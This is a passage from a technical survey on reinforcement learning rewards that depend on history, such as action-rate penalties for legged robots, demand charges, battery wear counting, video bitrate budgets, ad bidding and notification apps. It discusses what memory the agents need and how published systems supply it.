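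A recurrent network updates a set of numbers at each step and can learn to keep such a total. A transformer can instead look back at past steps directly, within a limited window. Wang and Li trained PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, both with an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) and without one. They ran each setting three times, for a million steps per run, on two tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum. Scores generally fell for both versions as the disguise became more complex, even though the best possible score stayed the same. The LSTM version did better on the more complex disguises.

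A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have, such as the full state of a simulator. In the door example, a critic that sees which room the agent is in correctly values entering at 9 for the treasure door and 0 for the tiger door. Lambrechts and colleagues prove that such a critic removes the error term caused by mixing histories, though their proof assumes a simple linear critic and compares upper limits on the error, not measured performance. They also say that many successful applications have benefited from extra information in training, citing work on drone racing and the control of fusion plasma. For a history-dependent reward, the critic must also see the missing memory, such as the pending bit. Even with better value estimates, the policy in the coffee example would still average 0.5, because it can't see whether there is an open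 order.

For delayed rewards, Han and colleagues use a critic that reads every state and action since the last reward. They split its estimate into one part for the earlier steps and another for the current step. Only the second part depends on the current action, so only that part affects the policy's gradient, which makes the gradient less noisy. On many simulated tasks where the reward arrived as a single total every 15 to 20 steps, even a version without the split beat the standard algorithm SAC. The method assumes that earlier steps never change which of two continuations is better, but in coffee delivery they can.

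Redistribution moves a late reward closer to the actions that led to it. RUDDER, for example, trains a network to predict the final return from the episode so far and rewards the agent for changes in the prediction. Suppose the coffee robot receives its reward only at the end of the day. A good predictor would raise its estimate as soon as the robot delivers an ordered coffee, so the robot would be rewarded immediately. But the same delivery without an order would not raise the estimate, so the robot still needs the pending bit to decide when to deliver.

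### Why adding memory may not be enough

An agent with enough memory may still never see the information it needs or learn to keep it. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this with five memory networks and a memoryless one, each with and without a bonus for exploring. They used three tasks:

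- *Hidden path.* The agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, and returns to the start whenever it steps off.
- *Early cue.* The agent must look at an object near the start and use it to choose the correct turn much later.
- *Recall.* The agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order.

The table shows average success rates over 10 runs for four of the networks. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet are related to transformers, but the study did not include a standard transformer. The bonus here is E3B, which rewards observations that differ from those earlier in the episode.

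| Task and reward | Bonus | Memoryless | LSTM | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden path, reward for success | No | 6% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Hidden path, reward for success | Yes | 0% | 17% | 56% | 63% |
| Hidden path, extra reward for progress | No | 5% | 26% | 75% | 67% |
| Early cue, reward for success | No | 35% | 50% | 49% | 76% |
| Early cue, reward for success | Yes | 50% | 98% | 91% | 97% |
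| Recall, reward for success | No | 0% | 91% | 0% | 33% |
| Recall, reward for success | Yes | 0% | 93% | 0% | 31% |

In the early-cue task, the agent sees only a small area around itself, and guessing succeeds half the time. Without the bonus, the LSTM did no better than guessing, but with it, the LSTM almost always succeeded. Somebody who tested the LSTM only without the bonus might wrongly conclude that memory doesn't help. In the recall task, the agent sees every symbol whatever it does, so the bonus made little difference.

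The hidden path shows that a task can need memory even if its reward does not. The reward for success depends only on the current step because the goal is visible, but the agent must remember where it stepped off the path and is never directly rewarded for doing so. Without any bonus, an extra reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised RetNet's success rate from 16% to 75%. Equally frequent rewards for revisiting known squares had the opposite effect, leaving all five memory networks with success rates between 2% and 7%, so the behavior being rewarded mattered more than how often the extra reward came.

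No network was best on every task. The LSTM did very well at recall but poorly on the hidden path, while RetNet did much better on the path but failed completely at recall. The training setup may partly explain these differences, since Malegaonkar and colleagues trained all the networks with one algorithm and shared settings.

Another experiment subtracted 1/128 from the reward for each step off the hidden path. The penalty didn't change the best policy, but without an exploration bonus, all six networks fell to a success rate of 0% because the agents learned to stay on squares they already knew were safe. With the E3B bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet recovered to 55% and 58%.

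## When do working systems reward an action by comparing it with earlier actions?

A robot learning to walk usually gets most of its reward for moving at a commanded speed. Another part normally compares each action with the one before to penalize abrupt changes, which make the robot shake and can keep it from working outside the simulator. Legged robots are a common practical case of history-dependent reward, and their designers usually give them at least some of the history that the reward depends on.

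### The action-rate penalty

The usual term is the *action-rate penalty*:

w ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

Here aₜ contains one command per joint, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If one joint's command moves from 0.2 to 0.8 in one step at w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. Making the same move in six steps of 0.1 reduces the total penalty to 0.006. If the command alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 at every step, the penalty adds up to 1.8 per second at 50 steps per second, a common control rate.

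In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a simulated Go2, Unitree's dog-sized four-legged robot, without such terms, using a reward that depended only on its velocity. The resulting policy vibrated the robot's legs and put its feet down at irregular intervals, yet its return was similar to that of another policy that trotted. On a real robot, vibration wastes energy and wears out the joints.

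It may also fail to transfer to a real robot, because many simulators apply unlimited motor torque instantly and a policy can learn to exploit this (Singh and Makhabel, 2026, *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*).

The penalty depends on the previous command, which can't always be determined from the robot's physical state. An action is usually a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller pulls the joint toward it. Motors respond with a delay, so a joint at rest at 0.3 may be holding that position, or it may have received the command 0.8 one step ago and not yet started to move. A new command of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.025 in the first case and none in the second, although the joint's angle and speed are the same.

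Including the next state in a per-step reward doesn't make it possible to compare aₜ with aₜ₋₁, because aₜ₋₁ comes before the current step. A penalty on joint acceleration, however, is already per-step, because it compares the joint's speed at the beginning and end of the step.

### Giving the policy its previous action

The standard fix is to add aₜ₋₁ to the policy's inputs. Singh and Makhabel do this for MicroDuck, a 25 cm tall two-legged robot with 14 motors. Of its walking policy's 61 inputs, 14 are the previous actions. The weight of the action-rate penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.4 during training, so that the penalty doesn't suppress early exploration. By the end, the penalty for the move from 0.2 to 0.8 is 0.144 instead of 0.036.

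An agent penalized for changing its command can do better if it sees its previous one. Suppose the best command for the task is 0.8, and a command a is penalized by (a − 0.8)² for missing it plus (a − aₜ₋₁)² for differing from the previous command, aₜ₋₁, which was 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Ignoring later steps, an agent that sees aₜ₋₁ chooses 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, for an average penalty of 0.09. An agent that doesn't see it chooses 0.65 in both cases, for an average penalty of 0.135.

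The previous action would often belong in the state even without the penalty. If motors respond late, a command that hasn't taken effect yet helps determine how the robot moves next. A designer may therefore include previous actions in a policy's inputs because of this delay, not because of the reward.

In at least one system, each critic's inputs closely match the rewards it handles. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot without a fixed task and chose the task afterwards. They used two critics. The one for tasks such as moving at a given speed doesn't receive the previous action, because those rewards depend only on the robot's motion. The one for penalties on abrupt actions, joint acceleration and sliding feet does receive it, as does the policy.

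Published weights are hard to compare between systems because reward scaling and action units differ from robot to robot. The humanoid robot in *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in 98 of 100 trials on real obstacles such as stairs and gaps. *STEP* also lists an action-rate weight of 0.1, but it multiplies the sum of all task terms by 0.02 and then by 0.8. The penalty for the move from 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore about 0.0006 instead of 0.036.

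### Second differences and curvature

The action-rate penalty also punishes steady motion, since a command that rises by 0.2 at every step keeps paying. A second-order penalty instead punishes changes in the rate of change. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, use both kinds of penalty for a Go2. Their second-order term is

w ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖²

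The second-order penalty is zero for the commands 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, because the command changes by the same amount each time. For 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, the changes are +0.6 and −0.6, which differ by 1.2, so with w = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 1.2² = 0.144. This is four times the action-rate penalty for the last change, which is 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036.

This term needs the last two actions, but the policy's inputs include only the previous one, with one value for each of the 12 joints. The reward therefore depends on history missing from those inputs. The real robot still walked with this policy. Joint speeds provide some evidence about earlier commands, and each action affects the second-order penalty for only two further steps. The training method adds up actual rewards over 16 steps before it relies on a critic, so it captures most of this effect directly. The robot might have walked more smoothly if the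 policy had also received aₜ₋₂.

Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, use a variant based on curvature. Go2-W is a Go2 with wheels instead of feet. If ȧ is the latest change in a joint's command and ä is the difference between its last two changes, the penalty for that joint is

w |ä| / (1 + ȧ²)^(3/2)

The denominator makes the penalty less sensitive when the command is already changing fast. A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 gets no penalty, while going from 0.2 to 0.8 and back to 0.2 gets a penalty of about 0.38 at w = 0.5.

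Matsuzawa and colleagues wanted to keep their robot's motors from overheating. When the robot rolled on its wheels, its legs gradually spread outward and the hip motors overheated. Regularly lifting the feet would bring the legs back in. Rewarding low temperatures directly was impractical, because the motors take tens of minutes to heat up and a training episode lasted only 40 seconds. They instead used goals that depend on a much shorter history, including smooth periodic motion and an equal load on all four legs.

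In a test on flat ground at about 28 °C, the robot running the manufacturer's controller reached 84 °C and shut down after 34 minutes. With the new policy, its temperature leveled off at around 60 °C and it ran for 51 minutes. The complete system, which used a second policy for stairs, later finished a 2.8 km outdoor course six times without overheating.

Matsuzawa and colleagues also tested which changes produced the foot lifting, with three training runs per condition. When they lowered the curvature weight from 0.5 to 0.1, one robot went back to rolling and the other two failed to learn to move forward properly. When they lowered both this weight and the weight on equal leg loads, all three went back to rolling. Lowering only the leg-load weight didn't stop the foot lifting. This suggests that a strong curvature penalty matters, but three runs per condition is a small sample, and no condition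 removed the penalty completely. The test measured gait in a simulator, so it doesn't show how much of the cooling came from this penalty.

Their two walking policies receive different memory. The rough-terrain policy receives its current observation and the previous one. Each contains the action before it, so together they provide exactly the two earlier actions that the curvature term needs. The flat-terrain policy receives two running averages of its observations. The faster average has a time constant of 0.029 seconds, which at 50 steps per second gives about half of its weight to the latest value and a quarter to the one before. That average is good evidence about the older of the two actions, aₜ₋₂, but doesn't determine it exactly.

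The leg-load term uses a longer history, comparing running averages of the joint torques. In the flat-terrain version, each update keeps 97.5% of the old average, so the average covers roughly the last 0.8 seconds if it updates once per control step. The policy's slower average has a time constant of only 0.144 seconds, and the inputs listed for the policy and the critic don't include torques.

### Time in the air

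Many walking robots also earn a reward for keeping a foot off the ground long enough, which discourages shuffling. In Legged Gym, the public training code that accompanies *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), the reward for each landing is the foot's time in the air minus half a second, multiplied by a weight. Before weighting, a 0.7-second swing adds 0.2 to the reward and a 0.3-second swing subtracts 0.2. The robot can land in the same position in both cases, so the reward requires a timer for each foot, which resets on contact. For a four-legged robot, this adds only four numbers to the state.

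The code uses these timers to compute the reward but doesn't pass them to the policy. Its standard observation includes the previous actions, and by default the critic gets the same inputs as the policy. The standard walking tasks in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's newer robot-training framework, do the same. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) used such tasks to train seven simulated robots. Each four-legged robot's policy has 235 inputs, including 12 previous actions but no air timer.

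The following table compares what some of the reward terms in these systems need with the past information that the policies receive.

| System | What the reward needs from the past | What the policy receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Last action | Last action | Nothing |
| Singh and Makhabel | Last action, foot timers | Last action | Timers |
| Sabatini and colleagues | Last action, foot timers | Last action | Timers |
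| Lyu and colleagues | Last action, foot timers | Five observations covering 0.08 seconds, each with the action before it | Timers |
| Amigo and colleagues | Last two actions | Last action and a gait clock | The action before last |
| Matsuzawa and colleagues, rough terrain | Last two actions, average torques | Last two actions | Average torques |

All six systems supply the last action, but only one supplies everything its reward depends on. Adding a short history may still leave out information the reward needs. Lyu and colleagues reward time in the air up to 0.3 seconds, but their five observations cover only 0.08 seconds, so they can't show when a longer swing began.

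Robots seem to learn well despite these gaps, and there are two plausible reasons. First, in a regular gait, a leg's position and speed indicate roughly how long its foot has been up. Second, with typical settings for PPO, the most common algorithm for legged robots, a reward that arrives 15 steps (0.3 seconds) after an action keeps 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, of its normal weight without passing through the critic, so errors in the critic's estimates matter less than they would if the algorithm relied on them after one step.

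Sabatini and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their version of SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, relies on the critic after only five steps. With the same rewards, it still matched PPO on all the four-legged robots and beat it on the humanoids. But neither algorithm received the timers as inputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether timers would have helped either one. The weight on air time was also only 0.01 for three of the robots, whereas for MicroDuck it is 3.5, above the 3.0 for tracking the commanded speed. A direct test would only require training the same robot with and without a few extra inputs.

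Amigo and colleagues use a clock instead of timers. They set a fixed schedule for when each foot should touch the ground, penalize the robot for departing from it, and give the policy four clock signals. The penalty then depends on the clock and the current contact forces, not on when the foot left the ground. The drawback is that the designer has to choose the rhythm in advance.

### Drones, cars and portfolios

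In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe a drone that won races against three human champions. Part of its reward penalizes the squared difference between successive commands. Four of the policy's 31 inputs are the previous command's thrust and three rotation rates. The main reward, for progress toward the next gate, compares the drone's distance from the gate before and after the step, so it needs no extra memory.

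In driving, the same idea appears as a penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In *Safe, efficient, and comfortable velocity control based on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an agent follows another car and chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Its reward includes a comfort term of −jerk²/3600, so switching from accelerating at 1 m/s² to braking at 1 m/s² in one step gives a jerk of −20 m/s³ and a penalty of about 0.11.

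The state contains only the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and their relative speed. The previous acceleration can't be determined from these, so the comfort term is history-dependent. Adding just the car's current acceleration to the state would make the term per-step. A real car can measure this directly, so a state description meant to cover the car's motion might well include it anyway.

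Financial trading has a similar structure because changing a position costs money. In *Learning to Trade via Direct Reinforcement*, Moody and Saffell (2001) use a reward that is essentially

pₜ₋₁ × (price change) − δ |pₜ − pₜ₋₁|

The position p is 1 for a bet that the price will rise and −1 for a bet that it will fall, and δ is the cost of trading one unit. Reversing a bet costs 2δ. The trading policy takes the previous position as an input because a new position requires a trade only if it differs from the previous one.

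Spreading a trade over several steps doesn't reduce this cost, because the cost isn't squared. The path-following controller for Go2-W has a similar penalty, 3‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, on changes in the velocity command u. A change of 0.6 in one direction adds a total penalty of 1.8 whether it happens in one step or six. The penalty discourages unnecessary reversals but, unlike a squared penalty, doesn't favor gradual changes. The controller receives the last two commands, though only the last one is needed to compute the penalty.

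A reward sometimes depends on what has changed since the previous action, as well as on the action itself. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of two assets and one doubles in price. The portfolio is now two-thirds in that asset. Choosing equal amounts again repeats the previous action, but requires selling a sixth of the portfolio. The trading cost therefore depends on the current holdings, which follow from the last allocation and the price changes since then. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) supplies both to its trading agent and charges a 0.25% commission on each trade.

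Trading fees also differ from action-rate penalties because a broker actually charges for changes in position, whereas a robot's owner cares about changes in commands only because of their effects, such as vibration and wear. If a simulator modeled those effects well enough, the designer could penalize them directly. Some of the history-dependence in robot rewards therefore comes from penalizing changes in commands as a convenient substitute for their effects.

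### Avoiding the comparison

Alternatively, the agent can choose the change in a control value instead of the new value. If its action is u = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, the penalty w‖u‖² depends only on the current action. The simulated cars in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) choose their jerk, so a comfort penalty on jerk needs no record of earlier actions. Similarly, the traffic-light agent in *IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) chooses between keeping the current phase and switching to the next, and its reward includes a penalty for switching.

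The state still has to contain the current target, because an increase of 0.1 has a different effect on a joint whose target is 0.2 than on one whose target is 0.8. If the state left out the target, the transitions, rather than the reward, would depend on history.

Engineers can also smooth the commands after the policy chooses them. A low-pass filter might send the motor 80% of the filter's last output plus 20% of the new command. If the command jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the output moves first to 0.32 and reaches about 0.74 after ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at 50 steps per second. The filter limits sudden jumps even if the policy is erratic, but it also slows the robot's reaction to a stumble. The filter's last output affects what the motor does next, so it should be in the state too.

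A third approach is to train the policy network itself to act smoothly. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2021) adds two penalties to the training objective. One applies when the network chooses different actions in successive states, and the other when it chooses different actions in nearly identical states. The reward doesn't change, so the critic has no extra quantity to predict. On a real quadrotor drone, the smoother controller used almost 80% less power. The drawback is that the critic's estimates of long-term reward leave out smoothness, so the designer has to balance it against the task by setting the strength of the two penalties.

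Xing and colleagues left their velocity reward unchanged and added examples of good behavior to the training data. The examples came from a conventional controller walking in the same simulator and made up 25% of the agent's stored experience. The Go2 learned a regular trot in all five training runs. The designer still has to describe the desired gait, but does so in the controller's cost function instead of the reward. Their system also used a low-pass filter, so the added data may not account for all of the smoothness. They warn that the policy could drift away from the trot during longer training, because the reward has no term that favors trotting.

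## Which practical goals depend on events further back?

An action-rate penalty depends only on the last fraction of a second, but an electricity bill can depend on a peak in power use three weeks ago, and a battery's wear can depend on a discharge that began yesterday. Even then, the agent often needs only a small summary of the past, such as a maximum, a total or the time since something last happened.

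### The highest value so far

Many large electricity customers pay for the energy they use plus a *demand charge* proportional to their highest load in the billing period. A customer with a battery can lower this charge by storing energy when the load is low and using it when the load is high. If the state contains only the time, the energy in the battery and the building's current needs, the demand charge is history-dependent. A load of 7 kilowatts (kW) raises the demand charge if the highest load so far in the billing period is 5 kW, but not if it is 8 kW.

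The solution is to put the running peak in the state and charge only for increases over it.

| Load (kW) | Peak before this step | Increase charged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |

The increases add up to 7, the final peak. The total charge equals the peak only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the same four charges would add up to about 6.3, and the agent could reduce that total by reaching the same peak later.

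Weber, Bušić and Zhu (2024), in *Reinforcement learning based demand charge minimization using energy storage*, tested this cost on recorded data from a French office building with solar panels. They trained a battery controller on 300 working days and tested it on 100 others, treated as five 20-day months. With a monthly demand charge of $10 per kW, the battery saved about $3.10 per day, including $0.80 from lower demand charges.

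The controller saved on demand charges in only one month, when it cut the peak by 10 kW. It left the peak unchanged in two months and raised it by 1 kW in the other two. Five months are too few to show how large the saving usually is.

The controller used the running peak. On the first day of a month it kept the load low, but once a higher peak was on record it charged the battery faster, since this no longer cost extra. To save computation, Weber and colleagues trained it on separate days and applied the full monthly price to each increase in the peak. In a real month, a high peak today makes later peaks cheaper. Training on single days leaves out this benefit, so the controller is probably too cautious early in the month.

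Investors have a similar goal when they want to limit *drawdown*, the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far. Suppose the value goes from 100 to 120, 90, 130 and 110. The largest drawdown is 30, from 120 to 90. To be penalized for this step by step, the agent must remember the highest value and the largest drop so far, and receive a penalty only when the largest drop increases. In this example, the penalty is 30 at the third value and zero afterwards, because the later fall from 130 to 110 is only 20. A simpler penalty on the current distance below the peak requires remembering only the highest value, but it expresses a different goal, since it also penalizes every step spent waiting to recover.

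### Battery wear

Charging and discharging a battery wears it out, and a deep cycle usually does more damage than a shallow one. Engineers often estimate the damage with *rainflow counting*, which splits the record of a battery's charge into cycles and assigns an amount of damage to each based on its depth. Small cycles can occur inside larger ones, which makes this difficult.

Suppose a battery falls from 90% charge to 20%, rises to 80%, falls to 40%, rises to 60% and finally falls to 10%. When the last fall passes 40%, the small cycle between 40% and 60% is complete. Rainflow counting removes it and treats the fall as a continuation of the earlier one from 80%. When the charge passes 20%, the cycle between 20% and 80% is also complete, and the fall now counts as starting from 90%. The final discharge therefore counts as 80 points deep, although the charge has fallen only 50 points since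 its last turning point.

Exact accounting requires a list of all turning points in unfinished cycles. Just before the final fall, the list is 90, 20, 80, 40, 60. Each new entry lies strictly between the previous two, so if charge is measured in whole percentages, the list can never have more than 101 entries. Storing it takes a finite amount of memory, but much more than storing a running peak.

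In *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, Kwon and Zhu (2021) add only the last three turning points to the state. At each step, the agent pays for the increase in the cost of the current swing, much as it pays for increases in peak demand. They state that these payments add up to exactly the rainflow cost, but this does not seem to hold for deeply nested cycles. In the example above, their update rule would keep only 80, 40 and 60, so it would count the final fall as 70 points deep instead of 80. In their model, damage grows exponentially with depth, so underestimating depth matters most for the deepest cycles.

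Kwon and Zhu's method is still closer to rainflow counting than the approximation they compare it with, which assigns an average amount of wear to each unit of energy moved. In that approximation, one 80-point fall in charge counts as the same wear as eight 10-point falls. In simulations with real electricity prices and grid signals, Kwon and Zhu found that their method did better.

Another option is to train on a convenient substitute reward and use rainflow counting only to check the result. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* for a group of batteries that together help balance a power grid. They keep the full list of turning points but use it only to find where each battery's ongoing swing began. The reward penalizes growth in that swing. They don't use the rainflow cost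 itself as the reward because it would arrive only when a cycle finished, which makes learning slow and unstable.

In a simulation with two batteries of 50 units each, the trained agent caused wear of 0.07 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 and 0.11 for a naive rule. But a better substitute reward did not always mean less wear. Srinivasa and colleagues also tested a greedy rule, which got a better reward than the naive rule in seven of their nine settings while causing more total wear. An agent that maximizes the substitute well could therefore still make the wrong trade-offs, so somebody has to check it against the full count.

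### Spending a fixed budget

A video encoder with a target of 500 kilobits per second can use 2,500 kilobits on a five-second clip. If the clip starts with a person talking and ends with a football match, the encoder should save most of those bits for the second half. Whether it has enough left for a detailed frame near the end depends on how many it has already used.

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that chooses how strongly to compress each frame of a video in VP9, a format that YouTube uses widely. The agent is based on MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that had learned to play chess, Go and Atari games. Its inputs include the target bitrate and the bits and quality of the frames encoded so far. Quality is measured from the average squared error over the whole clip, so running totals of bits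 and error are enough to compute the final result.

Mandhane and colleagues first used a Lagrange multiplier to penalize the agent for exceeding the bit limit. The penalty was hard to tune and gave poor results because each combination of video and target needs a different one. They replaced it with a reward that compares each new encoding with the agent's past results. For each video and target, the system keeps a moving average of earlier quality and of earlier overshoot. If the new encoding and the average both meet the limit, the agent gets +1 for better quality than average and −1 for worse. Otherwise, it gets +1 for exceeding the limit by less than the average and −1 for exceeding it by more.

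This makes the reward depend on earlier episodes as well as earlier frames. The same encoding might receive +1 at the start of training and −1 a week later, when the average has improved. Mandhane and colleagues note that adding the two averages to the state gives an equivalent problem without this dependence.

On 3,062 test clips, the agent produced files that were 6.28% smaller on average for the same measured quality, and it kept to the limit better than the standard encoder. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% after launch on part of YouTube's live traffic. But a DeepMind researcher said in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) that the agent was used for most videos on the site. Either way, this is one of the clearest cases of a widely used product with a reward that depends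 on a long history.

The agent's one notable failure was in slideshows, where it often gave more bits to the transitions than to the slides, even though viewers care about the slides. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules. The problem was how the reward measured quality, so more memory wouldn't have helped.

Advertisers also have fixed budgets. Their software bids in thousands of auctions per second, and money spent in the morning isn't available in the evening. This is stricter than a limit on average spending because the campaign stops when the money runs out. If the state includes the remaining budget and the time left, the reward at each step can be the value of the ads won in that period.

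*Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at Alibaba that adjusts its bidding level every 15 minutes. Its state includes the remaining budget and the time. When trained on the value won in each period, the agent still tended to bid high early and run out of money. The reward was correct, but the agent rarely tried saving its budget for later, so it didn't learn that spending early reduced the total value it won.

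Wu and colleagues replaced the reward for each action with the best total from any past episode in which the agent took that action in that state. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state. Real auctions are not deterministic, so the best past total may reflect luck. Suppose bidding high early wins 100 clicks on one day in ten and 20 on the others, while steady bidding always wins 50. Bidding high averages only 28 clicks, but its new reward would eventually be 100, compared with 50 for steady bidding. Wu and colleagues report that the system is in use and beat earlier methods on real data, so this risk may be small in practice.

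*PRO-Bid* (2026) describes a newer bidding system that also receives the remaining budget as an input. Its developers compared it with an existing reinforcement learning system for seven days on a large shopping platform.

Pinterest handles the budget with less learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a conventional controller adjusts the bids every few seconds, and the agent chooses that controller's settings once a day. The discount factor is 0, so the agent considers only that day's results. It estimates how each setting would change the amount spent and the cost per click, then combines the two as

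(change in spending) − β(d) × (change in cost per click)

Here d is the number of days left in the campaign. The designers chose the weight β(d) by hand. It starts to fall when seven days remain, because unspent money can roll over to the next day until the campaign ends. The designers therefore built into the formula the planning that an agent with a discount factor above 0 would otherwise have to learn.

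In a seven-day live test, this reduced the cost per click by 0.25% with no change in revenue. During the two months after the full launch, campaigns with at least a week left paid 0.98% less per click than a small comparison group and spent 0.59% less of their budgets. Campaigns closer to their end paid 0.72% less per click and spent 0.60% more. Zhou and colleagues did not statistically test the two-month figures, but spending changed in the direction the formula should produce.

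One reason for such cautious designs is that mistakes are expensive. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a slightly worse bidding policy at Meta can lose millions of dollars within hours, so the company doesn't put under-trained policies on live traffic. Even small random changes to bids, made for two weeks to collect training data, reduced performance on the affected traffic by about half a percent. Meta's method, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023), learns from recorded data and only tunes the existing policy, so it can't find strategies that differ much from the current one.

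### Repetition and recovery

Somebody who has just bought a television has little interest in advertisements for televisions, but may want to see them again in a few years. Choosing which advertisements to show this person is an example of a *recovering bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), the average reward for an option depends on how many rounds have passed since the agent last chose it. *NeurWIN* (2021) caps this count, so waiting past the cap makes no difference, and the relevant history can be stored as one capped counter per option.

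Suppose advertisement A is worth 2 if the user last saw it one step ago, 6 if two steps ago, and 10 if three or more steps ago. Advertisement B is always worth 5.

| Repeating pattern | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 5 |
| A, B | 5.5 |
| A, B, B | 6.7 |
| A, B, B, B | 6.25 |

An agent with the counter can still do badly if it doesn't plan. If it always picks the option with the higher immediate reward, it shows A again after two steps, because 6 is more than 5. It averages 5.5 and never learns that waiting one more step would be better.

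*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) names two products that limit repetition in notifications. Duolingo, the language-learning app, uses a version of the recovering bandit, and Instagram uses a penalty for lack of diversity.

The best-documented field trial is Oralytics, an app that reminds people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. Too many messages may annoy people or make them stop paying attention, so Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, subtract a cost from the reward for brushing. The cost depends on a weighted average of the last 14 decisions, or one week:

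Ā = c (Aₜ₋₁ + γAₜ₋₂ + γ²Aₜ₋₃ + … + γ¹³Aₜ₋₁₄)

Each A is 1 if the app sent a message and 0 if it didn't, γ is 13/14, and c makes the weights add up to 1. The latest decision has a weight of about 11% and the oldest about 4%. Sending another message incurs one penalty if Ā is above 0.8, and another if Ā is above 0.5 and the person has been brushing well. When the app has sent seven messages in the past week to someone who has been brushing well, the next message is penalized if all seven came in the more recent half of the week (Ā is 0.63), but not if they all came in the older half (Ā is 0.37).

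The penalty is a substitute for planning, as at Pinterest. The real goal is to maximize total brushing quality, and each session can be scored by itself, but how people respond to the next message depends on the past. An algorithm that planned ahead could learn this, but Trella and colleagues expected to have too little data, so they used a simpler algorithm that ignores the future and built the expected annoyance into its reward. The simpler algorithm also needs less memory. It uses only the current averages of messages and brushing, whereas predicting how Ā will change requires all 14 past decisions, because the oldest one drops out at each step.

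*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial with 79 participants, who each used the app for 70 days. The algorithm's inputs included both averages. It learned that messages helped in the evening when somebody had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that they didn't help in the morning when somebody had been brushing well, had received more messages and had opened the app. Re-running the trial in simulation suggested that neither pattern was due to chance. But the two situations differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much the earlier messages mattered. The trial also had no group without the cost, so it can't show whether the cost helped.

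HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with high blood pressure to walk more, accounts for the risk of annoying users in the agent's predictions, not in the reward as the previous app does. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a trial with 91 users in which the reward was based on the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision and did not depend on earlier messages. The algorithm instead tracks a "dosage" computed from the user's history, which *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) uses to estimate how a message now will affect later responses. A count of history-dependent rewards would therefore include the previous app but miss HeartSteps. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that studies report such limits on messages as part of the policy, not as a technical detail.

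Patrolling is similar, with places instead of advertisements. A robot that must cover ten rooms once needs only one bit per room to record whether it has been there. If a visit counts again after an hour, the robot needs a timer for each room. With one-minute steps and timers that stop at 60, the timers have up to 61¹⁰ (about 7 × 10¹⁷) combinations, far too many for a table of values.

The designer must also decide what resets a timer. If every visit resets it, a robot that returns to each room every 50 minutes never earns a reward. If only rewarded visits reset it, the same robot earns a reward on every second visit. Some patrol goals don't need timers if the robot can measure what the timer stands for. For example, a cleaning robot with a dust sensor can get a reward for the dust it removes, and that reward depends only on the current step.

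### Order and accumulated amounts

Rens and colleagues mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor and the filing of legal documents as tasks whose steps must follow a required order. They use these examples to motivate their method but did not test it on either.

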